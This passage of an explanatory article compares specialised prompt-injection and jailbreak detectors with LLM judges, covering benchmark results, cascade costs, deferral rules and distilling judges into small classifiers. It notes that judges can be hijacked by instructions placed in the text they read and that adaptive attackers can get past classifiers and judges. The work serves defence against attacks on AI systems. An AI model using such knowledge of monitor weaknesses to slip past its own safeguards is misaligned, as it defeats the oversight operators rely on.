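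Claude's recall of 0.94 on PIAtlas techniques is far higher, but the two results aren't directly comparable. Claude is a newer model, it labeled different attacks, and its instructions included a test for each class and rules for borderline cases. A list of category names and descriptions may not be enough for accurate labeling.

### Specialised systems and general models

BELLS-O, the benchmark by Waibl and colleagues, is the broadest comparison of the two approaches, covering 33 systems from 17 developers. None of its authors sells a detector. The general models all received the same instructions, which asked about harm. The table shows some of the leading systems on each task, along with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

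| Task | System | Type | Caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Qwen3Guard 8B | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Harmful requests | gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.2 | General | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.4 | General | 86.4% | 12.5% |
| Jailbreaks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 77.7% | 14.4% |
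| Prompt injections | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.6% | 14.4% |
| Prompt injections | PIGuard | Specialised | 92.1% | 0.3% |

On plain harmful requests, the best systems of each type were equally good. Qwen3Guard, the specialised system, took 0.19 seconds per prompt, while gpt-oss-120b took 0.72. Cost depended more on how the operator ran the system than on its type. Qwen3Guard cost 13 cents per thousand prompts when it processed them one at a time and less than half a cent when it processed them in batches.

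General models did better than specialised detectors on jailbreaks, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. Their median false positive rate was 14.2%, compared with 50.4% for specialised detectors. Part of that gap comes from how Waibl and colleagues define a jailbreak. They label a harmless request inside a jailbreak wrapper as harmless, but a developer who defines jailbreaks by their method would count many of these false alarms as correct. Among the general models, the closed frontier ones cost ten to a hundred times as much as the specialised systems.

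The result reversed again for prompt injection. No general model caught more than 69.2% of the injections, but these models had been instructed to look for harm, and many injections contain nothing harmful. Waibl and colleagues accept that better instructions might narrow the gap. PIGuard's false positive rate depends on the data, since it flagged 0.3% of the harmless prompts here but 29.5% of the harmless tool outputs in Liu's test on AgentDojo.

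Newer or larger general models mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching more jailbreaks. GPT-5.4, for example, flagged fewer harmless prompts than GPT-5.2 but also missed more attacks. Almost every system did badly on requests drawn in ASCII art, where letters are built from keyboard characters. General models caught a median of 10% of these attacks and specialised models 43%. The two detectors that did well also flagged most of the harmless ASCII art.

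Waibl and colleagues also found that a judge's score can be inflated when a model from the same family wrote the test data. A small Mistral model scored about 97% on harmful requests, suspiciously far ahead of the other systems, and another Mistral model had written the synthetic prompts. After the team had a different model paraphrase those prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores hardly changed.

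### Newer comparisons

A more recent eBay study, *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, October 2026), used 47,611 prompts to compare GPT-5.5 as a judge with two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and with Jev, a "decision model" from TypeSafe. Decision models answer a fixed question with a probability, which software can use to allow a case, block it or pass it on.

| System | AUC | Attacks caught at 0.5 | Harmless prompts flagged at 0.5 | Attacks caught at 1% FPR | Average time |
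|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.897 | 83% | 13% | 8% | 3.9 s |
| Jev | 0.871 | 35% | 5% | 13% | 0.19 s |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.757 | 7% | 10% | 1% | 0.04 s |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.714 | 9% | 14% | 1% | 0.05 s |

GPT-5.5 was the most reliable at ranking attacks above harmless prompts, but it took almost 90 times as long as the larger Prompt Guard. At a 1% false positive rate, however, it caught fewer attacks than Jev, and no system caught more than 13% of them.

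These results depend heavily on one dataset. BIPIA, a collection of indirect injections, supplies 86% of the attacks, and attacks make up 88% of the test set. Lan and colleagues stress that the mix doesn't resemble ordinary traffic.

Decision models look much better in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), which tested them on 150 attacks from the online game Tensor Trust and 150 harmless queries. At a threshold of 0.5, the largest decision model caught 96% of the attacks, while one with 0.8 billion parameters caught 11%. No model with at least 3 billion parameters flagged any of the harmless queries, although with so few queries the true false positive rate could be as high as 2.4%. One mid-sized model's detection rate rose from 73% to at least 96% when the researchers set its threshold for a 1% false positive rate. That threshold depended on one or two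 borderline queries, so a new sample might not show the same improvement.

Red Hat published its own comparison the same month as eBay's. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) compares Jev with Red Hat's guardrails on safety, cost and speed. Red Hat has a commercial interest in the outcome, so its benchmark carries less weight than a test by a company that sells neither product.

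### How judges go wrong

An LLM judge can apply a definition well only if it is written clearly. If the instructions don't specify whether a harmless story in a jailbreak wrapper counts as an attack, the model has to decide, and two models may decide differently. The instructions also can't supply facts missing from the text, such as whether a bill is genuine.

Small changes to the wording of an LLM judge's instructions can greatly change its results. One of Fomin's judges caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, depending on the wording. A developer who edits the instructions therefore has to test the judge again, on harmless prompts as well as attacks.

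The judge is also a language model, so an attacker can put instructions for it in the text it reads. *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026) examines this problem in text classifiers and reports that a confidence score often separates hijacked decisions from normal ones, but not reliably enough to use as a defence. Attackers who can study a particular defence and adapt to it can get past both trained classifiers and LLM judges.

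### Passing on the suspicious cases

Since small classifiers are cheap and judges are often more accurate, many developers combine them. The cheap classifier reads everything and sends some cases to a second stage. If the first stage costs c₁ per prompt, the second costs c₂ and a share e of prompts goes on to it, then

average cost = c₁ + e × c₂

In the two-classifier design of Cunningham and colleagues, the small classifier used a third as much compute as the large one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per request, the design averages 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of that. Replacing the small classifier with the probe, which uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, lowers the average to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth as much. Both results match the team's reported savings.

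A second stage can correct the first stage's false alarms but not its misses:

recall = share of attacks passed on × share of those that the second stage flags

If the first stage forwards 99% of attacks and the second flags 95% of those, recall is 94%. If the first stage forwards only 60%, recall can't exceed 60%, however good the judge is. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the small classifier's threshold low enough to forward the vast majority of known attacks. Such a low threshold would be intolerable if every flag led to a refusal, but in the final system only about one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe forwards is refused.

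The second stage can also be a person, but only for a small share of traffic. If a service handled a million exchanges a day and passed 5.5% of them to reviewers, checking each day's cases would take more than 900 hours at one minute per case.

Lan and colleagues tried a different rule, known as abstention or deferral. Their first stage decided the cases it was confident about and sent those with scores in the middle to GPT-5.5. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, the combined system had to send about 92% of all prompts to GPT-5.5, whichever first stage it used. It also blocked 41% to 46% of harmless prompts.

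The larger Prompt Guard gave the attacks it missed an average attack probability of only 1.1%, so a rule that forwards uncertain cases would have to forward nearly everything to include them. Rescaling the scores raised that average to 29% but didn't change the order of the prompts, so the system still had to forward just as many.

The reviewer, GPT-5.5, was also badly suited to the job. Lan and colleagues had set its threshold to miss as few attacks as possible, and at that setting it flagged 98.6% of the harmless prompts in the data used to choose the threshold. It could therefore correct few of the first stage's false alarms.

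Their estimate of the average penalty per prompt depends heavily on the mix of prompts. They assign a penalty of 1 for blocking a harmless prompt, 100 for missing an attack and 0.5 for each review, which averages about 1.39 per prompt with the larger Prompt Guard as the first stage. Blocking every prompt would average only 0.12, because 12% of their prompts are harmless. An operator whose traffic is nearly all harmless would get a very different result, and would have to measure it on that traffic.

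### Which confident decisions to trust

A high or low score doesn't show whether the classifier's training data included anything similar. Suppose a classifier has a single feature x and a raw score of z = 2x, and was trained on attacks near x = 2 and harmless prompts near x = −2. It gives a typical harmless prompt an attack probability of 1.8%. It gives a new kind of attack at x = −10 a probability of about two in a billion, so it is far more confident that this attack is harmless, even though no training prompt was near it.

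The Latent Diagnostic Taxonomy (2026), by Kongmanee and Thanapattheerakul of the security vendor TrendAI, addresses which confident decisions to trust. Their paper *Guarding LLMs With a Layered Prompt Injection Representation* describes a way to train a model to represent each prompt as a short list of numbers. A roughly straight boundary then separates attacks from harmless prompts, so a small classifier can tell them apart.

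With a representation like that, an operator could look at the training prompts closest to a new prompt as well as its score. If they all have the label that the classifier chose, the decision has some support. If no training prompts are nearby, or some have a different label, the operator could send the prompt to a judge even when the score is extreme. This would catch the attack at x = −10, but not an attack that the model represents as almost identical to ordinary harmless prompts, because the training prompts closest to that attack would all be labelled harmless.

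### Training a small classifier on a judge's labels

Developers can also use a large model's labels to train a small classifier, which then runs without the large model. The large model can give probabilities, called soft labels, instead of a plain yes or no. If it gives a prompt an attack probability q and the small classifier gives p, the loss is

loss = −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

This is lowest when p equals q, so the small classifier learns to be unsure about the cases that the large model found doubtful.

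Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe this way, using soft labels from a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. On about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose attempts were not used in training, the probe did better than the smaller of two separate classifiers and almost as well as the larger. Plain labels from the synthetic data worked about as well as the soft labels. Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than either alone, since the two tended to make different mistakes.

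The PIAtlas labels could serve the same purpose for techniques. A developer could train a small multi-label classifier on them and, if a definition changed, have Claude relabel the attacks before retraining. But the classifier would also learn Claude's consistent mistakes, so the developer would need some human labels to detect those mistakes.
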